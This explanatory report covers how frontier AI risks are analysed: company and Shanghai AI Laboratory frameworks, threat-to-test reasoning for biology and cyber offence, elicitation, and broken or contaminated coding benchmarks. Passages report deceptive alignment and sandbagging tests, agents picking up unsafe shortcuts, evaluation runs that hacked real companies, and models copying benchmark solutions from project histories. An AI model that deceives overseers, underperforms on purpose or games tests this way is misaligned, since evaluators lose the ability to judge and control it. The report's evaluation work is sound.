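# Risk analysis of frontier AI models in practice: from a general framework to a technical report

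## What is a frontier risk analysis report?

A frontier risk analysis report describes how an organisation tested particular AI models for severe risks and presents its evidence, conclusions and remaining doubts. Companies that build the most capable models write these reports about their own products, and research institutes write them about models built by others. The reports cover a few large-scale harms, such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control.

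Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) defines frontier AI as AI capable enough that it could have abilities dangerous to public safety. When a model's training ends, it is often unclear whether the model has such abilities, so someone has to find out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier systems as able to perform a wide range of tasks. This makes the work harder, because testers can't check a single intended use, as they could with a reactor or a braking system.

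A frontier risk analysis report is based on a risk framework, which is a standing document. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company framework is a policy that outlines how the company manages risk and justifies the claim that these practices keep risk at an acceptable level. A framework applies to every model the organisation will assess, including future models, whereas a report covers the models available to testers on a given date.

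The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has a framework that sets an early-warning limit for cyber offence, called a yellow line. The framework alone contains no findings about particular models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which the laboratory published in July 2025, reports how 18 models performed on a range of tests, including forty puzzles from professional hacking competitions. The best performer, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved a quarter of the puzzles, and the laboratory concluded that none of the 18 had crossed the yellow line. By contrast, in September 2026 OpenAI declared under its own framework that its forthcoming model Astra was the first to cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it limited the most dangerous capabilities to a vetted group of users, according to the newsletter The Signal (2026).

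These reports leave out most everyday harms from AI. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum gives the criteria a risk should meet to be included. The Forum is an association whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The model must add danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The harm must be severe, have a credible path to occurring, and either happen fast or be hard to undo. Developers have no agreed figure for "severe", but the Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

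By these criteria, the Forum's members have converged on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour. The Shanghai list has seven areas, including persuasion and collusion between AI agents. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's web page, groups the risks into four domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The seven test areas fall under only three of these domains. There is no separate test for accidents, such as a model's misjudgment in a power grid's control room.

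### The steps from a risk to a decision

The order of work comes from older industries. Ziosi and colleagues compare company frameworks with international standards such as ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, and the same sequence underlies both:

1. Identify the risks. Analysts work out what could go badly wrong and by what path. They may start from a disaster, say a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help bring it about. Or they start from something the model does well and ask who could misuse it.
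2. Analyse them. Testers measure how far the model could carry somebody along that path.
3. Compare the result with the limits in the framework. The standards call this step "risk evaluation", which causes some confusion, because AI researchers use "evaluation" for the tests in step 2.
4. Add safeguards: training the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, restrictions on who gets access, protection of the model's files against theft. The danger that remains afterwards is the residual risk.
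5. Decide. Ziosi and colleagues list the options an organisation should fix in advance: proceed, strengthen the safeguards, withhold release or stop development.

In practice, the process is iterative. Ziosi and colleagues want the comparison in step 3 done at least twice, once before safeguards are added and once after. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on how such documents support public statements, finds a similar sequence in Google DeepMind's framework, where early-warning tests are followed by risk assessments before and after mitigation.

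This is also why company frameworks tend to contain two kinds of limit. The first, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an enabling capability threshold, marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further protection. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology". The second is a threshold for acceptable deployment, which applies to the model with its safeguards in place. If a model reaches the first, the company must show that it meets the second before going ahead. A company can therefore write down in 2025 what it will do about an ability that no model has before 2027, without paying for the safeguards in the meantime. The drawback is that a headline such as "the model crossed the threshold" can be true while the company still judges release acceptable, so readers need to know which limit the headline refers to.

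The process is weak between steps 2 and 3. In the standards, risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often don't explain how a test result translates into severity or likelihood, or why the limit is set where it is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that company practice often lacks the rigour of other high-risk industries. The Forum partly concedes this point. Nuclear engineers can draw on historical failure rates for components, whereas AI developers rely mostly on qualitative judgment, and any numbers they give often come from experts' estimates.

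### What counts as evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers prompt it well and give it suitable tools. Examples include the hacking puzzles and a Shanghai test in which models look for errors in laboratory protocols. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do under ordinary instructions. For instance, the Shanghai laboratory checks whether models under pressure state things that contradict their own beliefs, and whether they deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging). A model can be highly capable without having harmful tendencies, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

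Studies with people come closer to measuring the harm. They can show whether a person does a task better with the model than with other resources, or whether a conversation with a model changes somebody's mind. Safeguard tests measure the protection rather than the model. In version 1.5 of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a training method meant to make models harder to manipulate. It reduced the shifts in the models' opinions by up to 62.36%.

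The last kind of evidence is the record of what has already gone wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents. The Signal reported them under a headline about AI companies accidentally hacking real companies, which nobody had designed a test for. Incident data is useful because it records real events, but it is available only after something has gone wrong, and it includes only what somebody thought to look for.

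Some tests mix these kinds. The Shanghai questions on hazardous biology and chemistry measure both a model's knowledge and whether it refuses to answer. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so a report needs to separate knowledge from refusal to inform readers about capability.

### Yellow lines, red lines and the three zones

The Shanghai laboratory uses two lines to sort its results into three zones, each linked to an action. The red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. The yellow line serves as an early warning and marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome. To set both lines, the laboratory uses a method it calls E-T-C analysis, asking in what setting, through whom and with which model abilities a harm could occur.

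| Zone | Where the model stands | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line, short of the red | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately mitigated |

Each model gets a zone for each risk, so the same model can be green for cyber offence and yellow for persuasion. In July 2025 the laboratory placed no model in a red zone. All 18 models were green for cyber offence and for uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and for deception, with some reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory wrote only that it could not rule out that most models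 belonged in yellow. The test results were not reassuring, and a firmer verdict would have needed more detailed study of the threats. The laboratory assigned no zone for collusion because it holds that this risk depends on more than what a single model can do.

The coloured zones are less binding than the table suggests. A developer that finds its own model in the red zone can stop work on it. But the Shanghai laboratory mostly tested models from companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and it has no power to suspend them, so its zone ratings are only advice to those who do.

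### How these documents developed

The first company frameworks appeared in late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, while METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote a primer on the idea. The UK government's early guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, recommended the same core practices of setting thresholds beforehand, committing to specific safeguards at each, and being ready to pause if those safeguards are missing. In May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a wave of frameworks followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

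No Chinese developer is on that list. In 2025, AI Frontiers observed in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. This is partly why the Shanghai framework is interesting. The laboratory published it with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, around the World AI Conference of July 2025, and released test results with it.

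Developers have mostly published their own results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests, behaviour and safeguards. Companies have largely chosen how much to include, and Ziosi and colleagues note that in some frameworks developers reserve the right to redact. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also give the European AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Within weeks of the Code's publication, METR (2025) drafted a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter.

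By 2026, some reports were no longer tied to product launches, including Anthropic's Risk Reports and the second Shanghai report, which Liu and colleagues finished in February 2026. The Shanghai report covers 13 models, all new to the series, and updates five of the seven risk areas. Liu and colleagues say they updated it because models had become more capable, agents that plan and act by themselves had spread, new types of risk had appeared, and openly downloadable models had become more widely used, accounting for about a third of usage on the OpenRouter platform in late 2025. Concordia AI also issues periodic monitoring reports, and their findings can change quickly between editions. According to the list of posts on its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026 while loss-of-control safety stagnated, and by August Concordia AI's risk indices had risen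 severalfold, with several models past a key threshold.

### Who writes them, and what each can see

A model's developer has the most information for analyzing its risks, including access to the model before release, versions without the usual refusals, training records and usage logs. It also has a commercial interest in what the analysis finds. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which introduces its monitoring platform, Concordia AI objects that developers' self-assessments follow no common standard and lack independent verification, so readers cannot compare companies or check their assessments.

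An outside institute can compare models across companies. Liu and colleagues applied one set of methods to models from ten developers, which no company does in its system card. But the Shanghai laboratory accessed every proprietary model in its 2025 report through the vendor's commercial interface, so it could not inspect the model's internals or retrain it. If the vendor has added a filter, such tests measure the model and filter together, and a low score may be due to the filter. The laboratory ran its own copies of most open models but used vendors' interfaces for the largest. Outside tests can also lag behind new releases. The second report included no model released after 31 January 2026, and by September OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced more capable ones. Concordia AI adds that one-off outside tests cannot show a trend, and therefore argues for monitoring the same 15 developers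 repeatedly.

Governments do some testing themselves and also supply tools to others. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, ran its hacking puzzles on Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Government testers may know things about real attackers that companies and academic laboratories don't. But they rely on the developer for access to the model, and where no law compels access, they see only what the developer agrees to show.

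## How does a general risk become a test that can be run?

A risk such as "biological catastrophe" is too broad to test. To get from there to something measurable, such as how many mistakes a model finds in a laboratory protocol, analysts work through six steps:

1. Harm. They name the outcome they want to prevent, say mass deaths from a deliberately caused epidemic.
2. Threat scenario. They describe who or what could cause the harm with a model, in which setting and by which steps.
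3. Obstacle. They ask at which step attackers fail today. Many people can read about a difficult technique, for example, and few can carry it out. Where there is no attacker, as with a model that copies itself to other machines, they ask where the AI system itself now fails.
4. Capability. They work out what a model would have to do to remove the obstacle.
5. Proxy test. They choose a safe task that seems to draw on the same capability.
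6. Metric. They turn performance on the task into a number that they can compare with a human baseline or a limit.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework contains a short example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study of twelve companies by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, reproduces it. The harm is the automated compromise of a company network that follows best security practice. In the threat scenario, an attacker automates every step from breaking in to stealing secrets or demanding a ransom, and does so either quickly or for much less than it would cost on the black market. This implies that the time and price of skilled people are what limit such attacks today. The capability is autonomous cyber operations, which Meta illustrates as reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at the level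 of a professional. In these hacking puzzles, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text, the "flag".

Meta's example includes the proxy test in the definition of the capability. A model that solves the puzzles but cannot navigate a real company network would still count as having the capability. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Each of the six steps can look reasonable by itself and still move the test a little further from the harm.

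### E-T-C analysis

The Shanghai laboratory builds its threat scenarios from three parts:

- The deployment environment (E) is the context in which the model operates and the constraints on it.
- The threat source (T) is where the danger comes from. For misuse, this means the people who might misuse the model.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

A threat scenario is a specific combination of the three, so the risk can change when only one of them does. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply the method to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They count the field of use, the kinds of users, the regulations and the available oversight as parts of the environment. If a company first offers a model through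 its own website and later releases the weights, the model's capability stays the same, but the company can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability triggers for open-weight models. They also add a fourth dimension, societal resilience.

In its July 2025 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory applies E-T-C analysis twice. It first describes a whole risk area, such as cyber offence, and then writes a narrower "evaluation triplet" for each experiment within it. The triplet is meant to connect the experiment to the analysis of the whole risk area.

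### From a biological attack to a laboratory protocol

For biology, the laboratory starts with four classes of actor from a 2024 analysis by Rose and colleagues. It puts them under "environment" because they differ in the resources they can reach. The table's last column gives the help experts expect each class to get from a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work.

| Class of actor | People and knowledge | Facilities | Expected help |
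|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Less than undergraduate biology | Basic, at home | Significant |
| Highly skilled individuals | One person with postdoctoral expertise in a specific field | Limited | Significant |
| Somewhat capable groups | Tens of researchers with doctoral expertise in narrow fields | Possibly a university laboratory or similar | Significant |
| Moderately capable groups | Hundreds of researchers at doctoral level, though not world-class | Sophisticated, short of the state of the art | Moderate |

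Under "threat source", the laboratory lists three ways AI could add to the danger: making known agents easier to obtain, making existing agents more harmful, and speeding up the development of new ones. It then divides the path to an attack into six stages, which it calls ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification.

Four classes of actor, three threat sources and six stages give 72 combinations, far too many to test one by one. To narrow them down, the laboratory picks the two capabilities that experts expect to help the most. The first is expert-level scientific knowledge and reasoning, which matters mainly in ideation and design. Experts expect it to give considerable help to everyone in the table except novices. The second is troubleshooting practical laboratory work, which matters mainly in the build stage.

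The laboratory's reason for testing troubleshooting is that technical execution is often the main barrier in the build stage. Experiments fail for reasons that a textbook doesn't cover, and an experienced colleague can often spot the cause. If a model can do the same, people without such a colleague get further than they otherwise would.

The main proxy test is BioLP-Bench, a set of 800 cases made from biological laboratory protocols. Each case contains a planted error that would make the procedure fail. The model has to find the error and ignore harmless changes, and a second model grades the answer against the original text. Human experts, meaning people with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on laboratory experience, find 38.4% of the errors. The AI laboratory also uses ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about what to change when a procedure goes wrong.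 Experts answer 79% of these correctly. Both tests measure the share of correct answers, so a reader can compare a model's score directly with that of the experts.

This reasoning is sensible, and a reader can follow it from start to finish. Its weakest part is the obstacle, because the entries in the last column of the table are experts' hypotheses about what stops novices. If those hypotheses are wrong, even a careful test will measure the wrong thing.

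### Two tests for cyber offence

For cyber offence, the laboratory distinguishes two ways a model could do harm. In the "uplift" scenario, the model helps a human attacker get more done or manage attacks that were previously too difficult. In the "autonomy" scenario, the model carries out the attack itself, from reconnaissance to final objective, which would let one person run many attacks at once. Each scenario has its own triplet and test.

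| | Helping a human attacker | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the scenario | A person with some knowledge who uses the model against known weaknesses | An agent that needs minimal human guidance |
| Test | CyBench: 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions | PACEbench: 15 scenarios in July 2025, 32 in February 2026 |
| Task | Find the flag in a single puzzle | Exploit real software flaws, tell weak machines from sound ones, move from one machine to the next, get past a firewall |
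| Limits in July 2025 | One run of 30 messages, with up to three answers | Five attempts of up to 150 steps each |
| Metric | Share of puzzles solved | Weighted share of scenarios completed |

The laboratory wrote PACEbench because it thought existing tests measured "toy attacks", covering isolated stages of an attack and leaving out the defences. Nine of the original 15 scenarios each use one published software flaw. Three involve several machines, and most of these mix secure machines with vulnerable ones. One scenario is a full chain, in which breaking into the first machine gives the model the access it needs to reach the next. In the last two, a firewall inspects everything the model sends. The nine flaws also have a human baseline, with success rates between 28% and 86% among people who tried them on a public training platform.

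PACEbench fits its scenario fairly well. CyBench fits less well, because its scenario involves a model helping a human, but in the test the model works through each puzzle alone, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) with standard hacking tools. Both tests therefore measure what a model does alone, and they differ in how long and realistic their tasks are.

The laboratory justifies the choice by arguing that the puzzles test separate skills that an attack requires, such as breaking a cipher or taking apart a program. A model with one of these skills can help someone who lacks it. This is plausible, but the amount of help also depends on the person. An expert gains little from a model that solves puzzles the expert could already solve. And a model that gets most of the way through a puzzle and then stalls scores zero on it, although a person working with the model might spot the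 mistake and finish the puzzle. The laboratory noticed that models rarely recovered from a wrong first answer, and a human partner would be useful at that point. Liu and colleagues kept the same division between the two tests in the February 2026 report.

### What gets lost on the way

The laboratory excluded some capabilities before testing began. In biology, it left out three because no standard benchmark existed: carrying out biological research autonomously, operating specialised biological software, and general-purpose models trained on biological data. It conceded that these could help attackers to a qualitatively different degree. In cyber offence, it left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and writing malicious software, for lack of time and resources. These decisions are understandable, but they mean that the availability of tests partly determined which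 dangers were tested, and a capability too new to have a benchmark may be the one that most needs attention. Readers of the summary verdict for biology or cyber offence need to know that it doesn't cover these capabilities.

The tests also leave out the actor's resources. The biological scenario distinguishes a novice at home from an organisation with hundreds of researchers, but a protocol question doesn't specify a user, so one score has to stand for all four classes of actor. The cyber scenarios range from criminals who hide behind anonymous servers to state teams with private stocks of undisclosed software flaws. The triplets keep the word "environment", but in the experiments it means the testers' own sandbox rather than the attacker's situation. The laboratory acknowledges that a study with people would be the most direct method for biology, and treats its automated tests as a first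 pass that shows when such a study is worth the effort.

The capability also becomes narrower when it is turned into a test. In the biological triplet, troubleshooting includes drawing on diverse sources and giving personal advice over several rounds, and the laboratory notes that advanced models can also work from images. BioLP-Bench tests only one part of this, finding an error in a text. The laboratory excluded the benchmark questions on figures and tables because they need image input. Someone whose experiment has failed may have a photograph of the result and not know which step to suspect, which is a different and harder problem.

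Combining several results into one metric can hide the differences that matter. For hazardous biological knowledge, the laboratory averages four numbers into a "safety score": one minus the accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions, one minus the accuracy at predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. Take two imaginary models. The first answers every knowledge question correctly and refuses every harmful request:

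(0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

The second gets every knowledge question wrong and refuses nothing:

(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

The two models get the same score, but the first becomes dangerous once someone removes its refusals, while the second lacks dangerous knowledge. This difference is crucial for an open-weight model.

PACEbench has a similar problem. Single flaws count for 30% of the score, multiple machines for 20%, the full chain for 20% and the firewall scenarios for 30%. A model could therefore score 0.8 without completing the full chain, the scenario closest to an attacker acting alone. The scoring rules also confusingly label the firewall category "security hardening" and describe it as a measure of defensive ability, although the model's task is to get past the firewall.

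The clearest failure of construct validity concerns "uncontrolled AI research and development". The July 2025 experiment under this heading measured deceptive alignment, which means that a model appears to pursue the goal its developers set while secretly pursuing another. A reader would expect it to test whether a model can do AI research by itself, fast enough that people lose track of it. A model could have this ability without being deceptive, or the reverse. The laboratory reported that no model had crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, but its finding concerned deception.

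The choice is partly defensible, because deception is a plausible reason why AI research would become *uncontrolled*, and a capable researcher with honest aims is less worrying than one without. But the experiment doesn't test the other half of the risk, which is the ability to do the research. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues accurately relabelled it "Deceptive Alignment Evaluation" but left it under the old heading. They also added two experiments. The first looks at "misevolution", where agents pick up unsafe shortcuts from their accumulated memory or build and reuse unsafe tools. The second follows agents on Moltbook, an online community, to see whether they become less safe as they absorb what others post there. Neither measures how well a model does AI research.

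### Other routes from risk to test

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a risk has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it. Four closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's, and the fifth is that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI then defines capability levels for each tracked risk. For AI self-improvement, one threshold is improving by a full model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

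This threshold's name matches what it measures, which is the speed of AI research. A fast, honest researcher would meet it as readily as a deceptive one. But the company could confirm a speed-up lasting several months only after using the model for those months, so it needs an earlier, less direct test as a warning. The filter determines which risks deserve a test but not which task to use. Stelling and colleagues also point out that OpenAI doesn't explain why the risks it excludes fail the criteria.

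Meta works backwards from outcomes. Its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) bases thresholds on how far a model would facilitate specific threat scenarios. This is closer to E-T-C analysis, although Meta starts with the catastrophe, while the Shanghai laboratory, at least in biology, spends more effort on who the attackers are. Version 2 of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework also lists potentially catastrophic outcomes that need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously.

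All three organisations choose what to test according to what they can measure. Difficulty in measuring a danger is a poor reason to think it is small. The best available practice is probably to publish a list of what the tests leave out, as Meta does for outcomes and the Shanghai laboratory does for capabilities.

### How well companies explain their reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists threat modelling among the practices that many company frameworks describe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has the most detailed evidence on whether the frameworks also show this work to the reader.

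Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% for partial coverage with sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency.

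The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve companies would score 54%. On risk modelling, which covers the route from harm to capability, Meta scores highest at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. The other ten score between 4% and 29%.

According to the study, only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps, which shows where the company thinks a model would matter. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but doesn't appear to connect it to any scenario. All twelve companies score 10% or less on using the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to update their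 risk models, and on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

I would trust the broad finding that most companies don't show their reasoning, but make little of a gap of a few points between two of them. The figures measure documents, and a company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises. They also measure whether a framework describes a process, even if that process is badly designed. xAI comes second for risk modelling but last, with 5%, for treating the risks it has modelled. The benchmark, from Campos and colleagues, is deliberately demanding, and three of them, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on the study. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 to write its framework, which came third with 24%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, at 20% to 5%, because it covered more than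 frameworks.

The companies have some reasons for leaving scenarios out. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication from its framework because it considers research on them immature and often lacking in clear threat models or developed methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) stresses that frameworks have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged, which makes a precise causal account hard to write. These are better reasons for writing rough scenarios with stated doubts than for omitting them.

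Secrecy is a stronger reason, because a detailed account of where weapon-makers fail, and what would help them, is useful to weapon-makers. A company could deal with this by showing the full threat model to an outside expert and publishing only the expert's verdict. Anthropic came closest in its May 2025 policy, the version SaferAI assessed. The company expected audits of its security arrangements to include independent validation of the threat modelling, but made no such commitment for its main risk areas.

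## Does a test score show what the model can do?

A test score records what a model did with a particular prompt, set of tools, time limit and grading program, but analysts need to know the most it could do for a determined user. If the score overstates that ability, a developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the score understates it, the developer may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability (a rule-out) and release it without safeguards. For a safety report, the second error is usually worse. In tests of propensity, a model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

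### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full capability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts, computing time and sometimes extra training. Weak elicitation is hard to detect from a score, because a model that ran out of turns gets the same zero as one that could never solve the puzzle.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory gave models a single run at each CyBench puzzle, with a limit of 30 messages, which allowed about 15 exchanges with the sandbox. On GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, it allowed 75 messages and five attempts. The models therefore had less opportunity to show a dangerous skill than a harmless one, when a report on severe risks should give them more.

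The laboratory separated runs that ended in wrong answers from runs that hit the message limit. Strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini also hit the limit on hard puzzles, which the laboratory interpreted as a sign that they had stopped making progress. That may be right, but a run cut off after 15 exchanges doesn't show whether the model was stuck or just needed one more exchange.

Small changes in settings can change a score a lot. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved two of the 40 puzzles with its reasoning mode off and seven with it on. The laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with reasoning off, so that model's score may be too low. But a fixed correction wouldn't work, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the same result in both modes on PACEbench, the laboratory's more realistic cyber test.

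For the PACEbench scenarios with a single software flaw, the laboratory wrote a short prompt and a long one that described the solution. The long prompt generally raised success rates, but some models succeeded only with the short one. To find a model's upper limit, testers therefore need to try several prompts and keep the best result for each task.

Refusals also lower scores, so a score can understate what the model could do for an attacker who might later find a way around them. The usual remedy is to test a version without the safety training. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up its Codex harness, the software through which the model runs commands and uses tools. Without such help, outside testers may get lower scores than the model is capable of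 because they are inexperienced with it.

OpenAI likewise tested its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, without production safeguards on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Scores from tests without safeguards exaggerate what an ordinary customer can get from the product but are closer to what somebody could get after stealing the model's files or defeating its safeguards. A report needs to state whether the tested version had safeguards, and ideally gives results with and without them.

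### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try again. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 - p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 - (1 - p)^k

If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p = 0.15, its chance of succeeding at least once in k = 5 attempts is 1 - 0.85^5, or about 56%. With twenty attempts, the chance is about 96%.

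Real attempts at a task are not independent, because the model has the same training and usually the same instructions each time. A mistake it made once is likely to recur, and if a task requires knowledge the model lacks, it may fail on every attempt. An average score also doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. The table shows three imaginary models that each score 15% on a test of twenty tasks.

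| Chance of success on each task | Expected score, one attempt | Expected score, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on all twenty | 15% | 56% |
| 30% on ten, zero on the other ten | 15% | 42% |
| 100% on three, zero on the other seventeen | 15% | 15% |

Applying the formula to an average score therefore gives an upper limit on how much fresh attempts under the same conditions could add. To find out where a model falls below that limit, testers have to run each task several times and publish each task's success rate. An attacker who studies the failed attempts and changes the instructions could exceed the limit, because it applies only when the conditions stay the same.

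In the Shanghai CyBench test, the best model solved a quarter of the puzzles in single runs. If that was its true average, the formula gives an expected score between 25% and 76% with five runs. That range is too wide to rule out the capability with confidence. The test is also small. Each puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the top model beat the next group by one puzzle.

The laboratory found that 83 of the 90 successes came on the first of the three answers allowed in a run. A second answer within a run follows from the same earlier reasoning, including any mistakes in it, whereas a new run starts afresh. The finding therefore doesn't show how often a new run would succeed, or that further runs would add little.

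For PACEbench, the laboratory used the opposite setting, allowing up to five attempts of 150 steps each. It added some randomness so that the attempts would differ, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 15% chance per attempt would get full credit more often than not. This measure suits an attacker who loses nothing by failing. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the success rate of a single attempt matters more. The threat scenario should determine the number of attempts, and a report should give both the single-attempt and multiple-attempt success rates.

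Readers also can't compare PACEbench totals across the two Shanghai reports. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues cut the limit for single-flaw tasks to 80 steps, more than doubled the number of scenarios and changed the weights. A model could get a different total in the second report without having changed.

### Contaminated, broken and saturated tests

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the problems or their solutions and the model can answer from memory. A task is broken if its grading rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

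The most detailed recent figures come from two OpenAI audits of popular coding benchmarks. The tasks in both are ordinary programming, but OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Each task comes from a real software project, and the model has to change the code so that it passes every grading test, without seeing those tests.

The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that experts selected from a pool of 1,699 to exclude faulty ones. By February 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

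The most common fault was a test that required details the task description never mentioned. One test required a particular function name, so a working solution that used another name failed. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If the rest are sound, a model that never guesses or remembers an unstated requirement can score at most about 84%. The slowdown at 80.9% may therefore be due more to faults in the benchmark than to the models' limits.

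Contamination, in contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description did not call for, and the model's reasoning included information about that setting from the project's later history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and check what they had memorized. All three could reproduce exact details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

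OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* soon retracted the company's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 were confirmed as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Some prompts left out necessary requirements, and others pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

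The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and memory or copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

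Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, reviewed the successful solutions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and found that the model had retrieved 63% of them rather than working them out. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This is a much smaller fall than the 63% would suggest, presumably because the model could solve many of these problems itself but looked up the answers when they were available.

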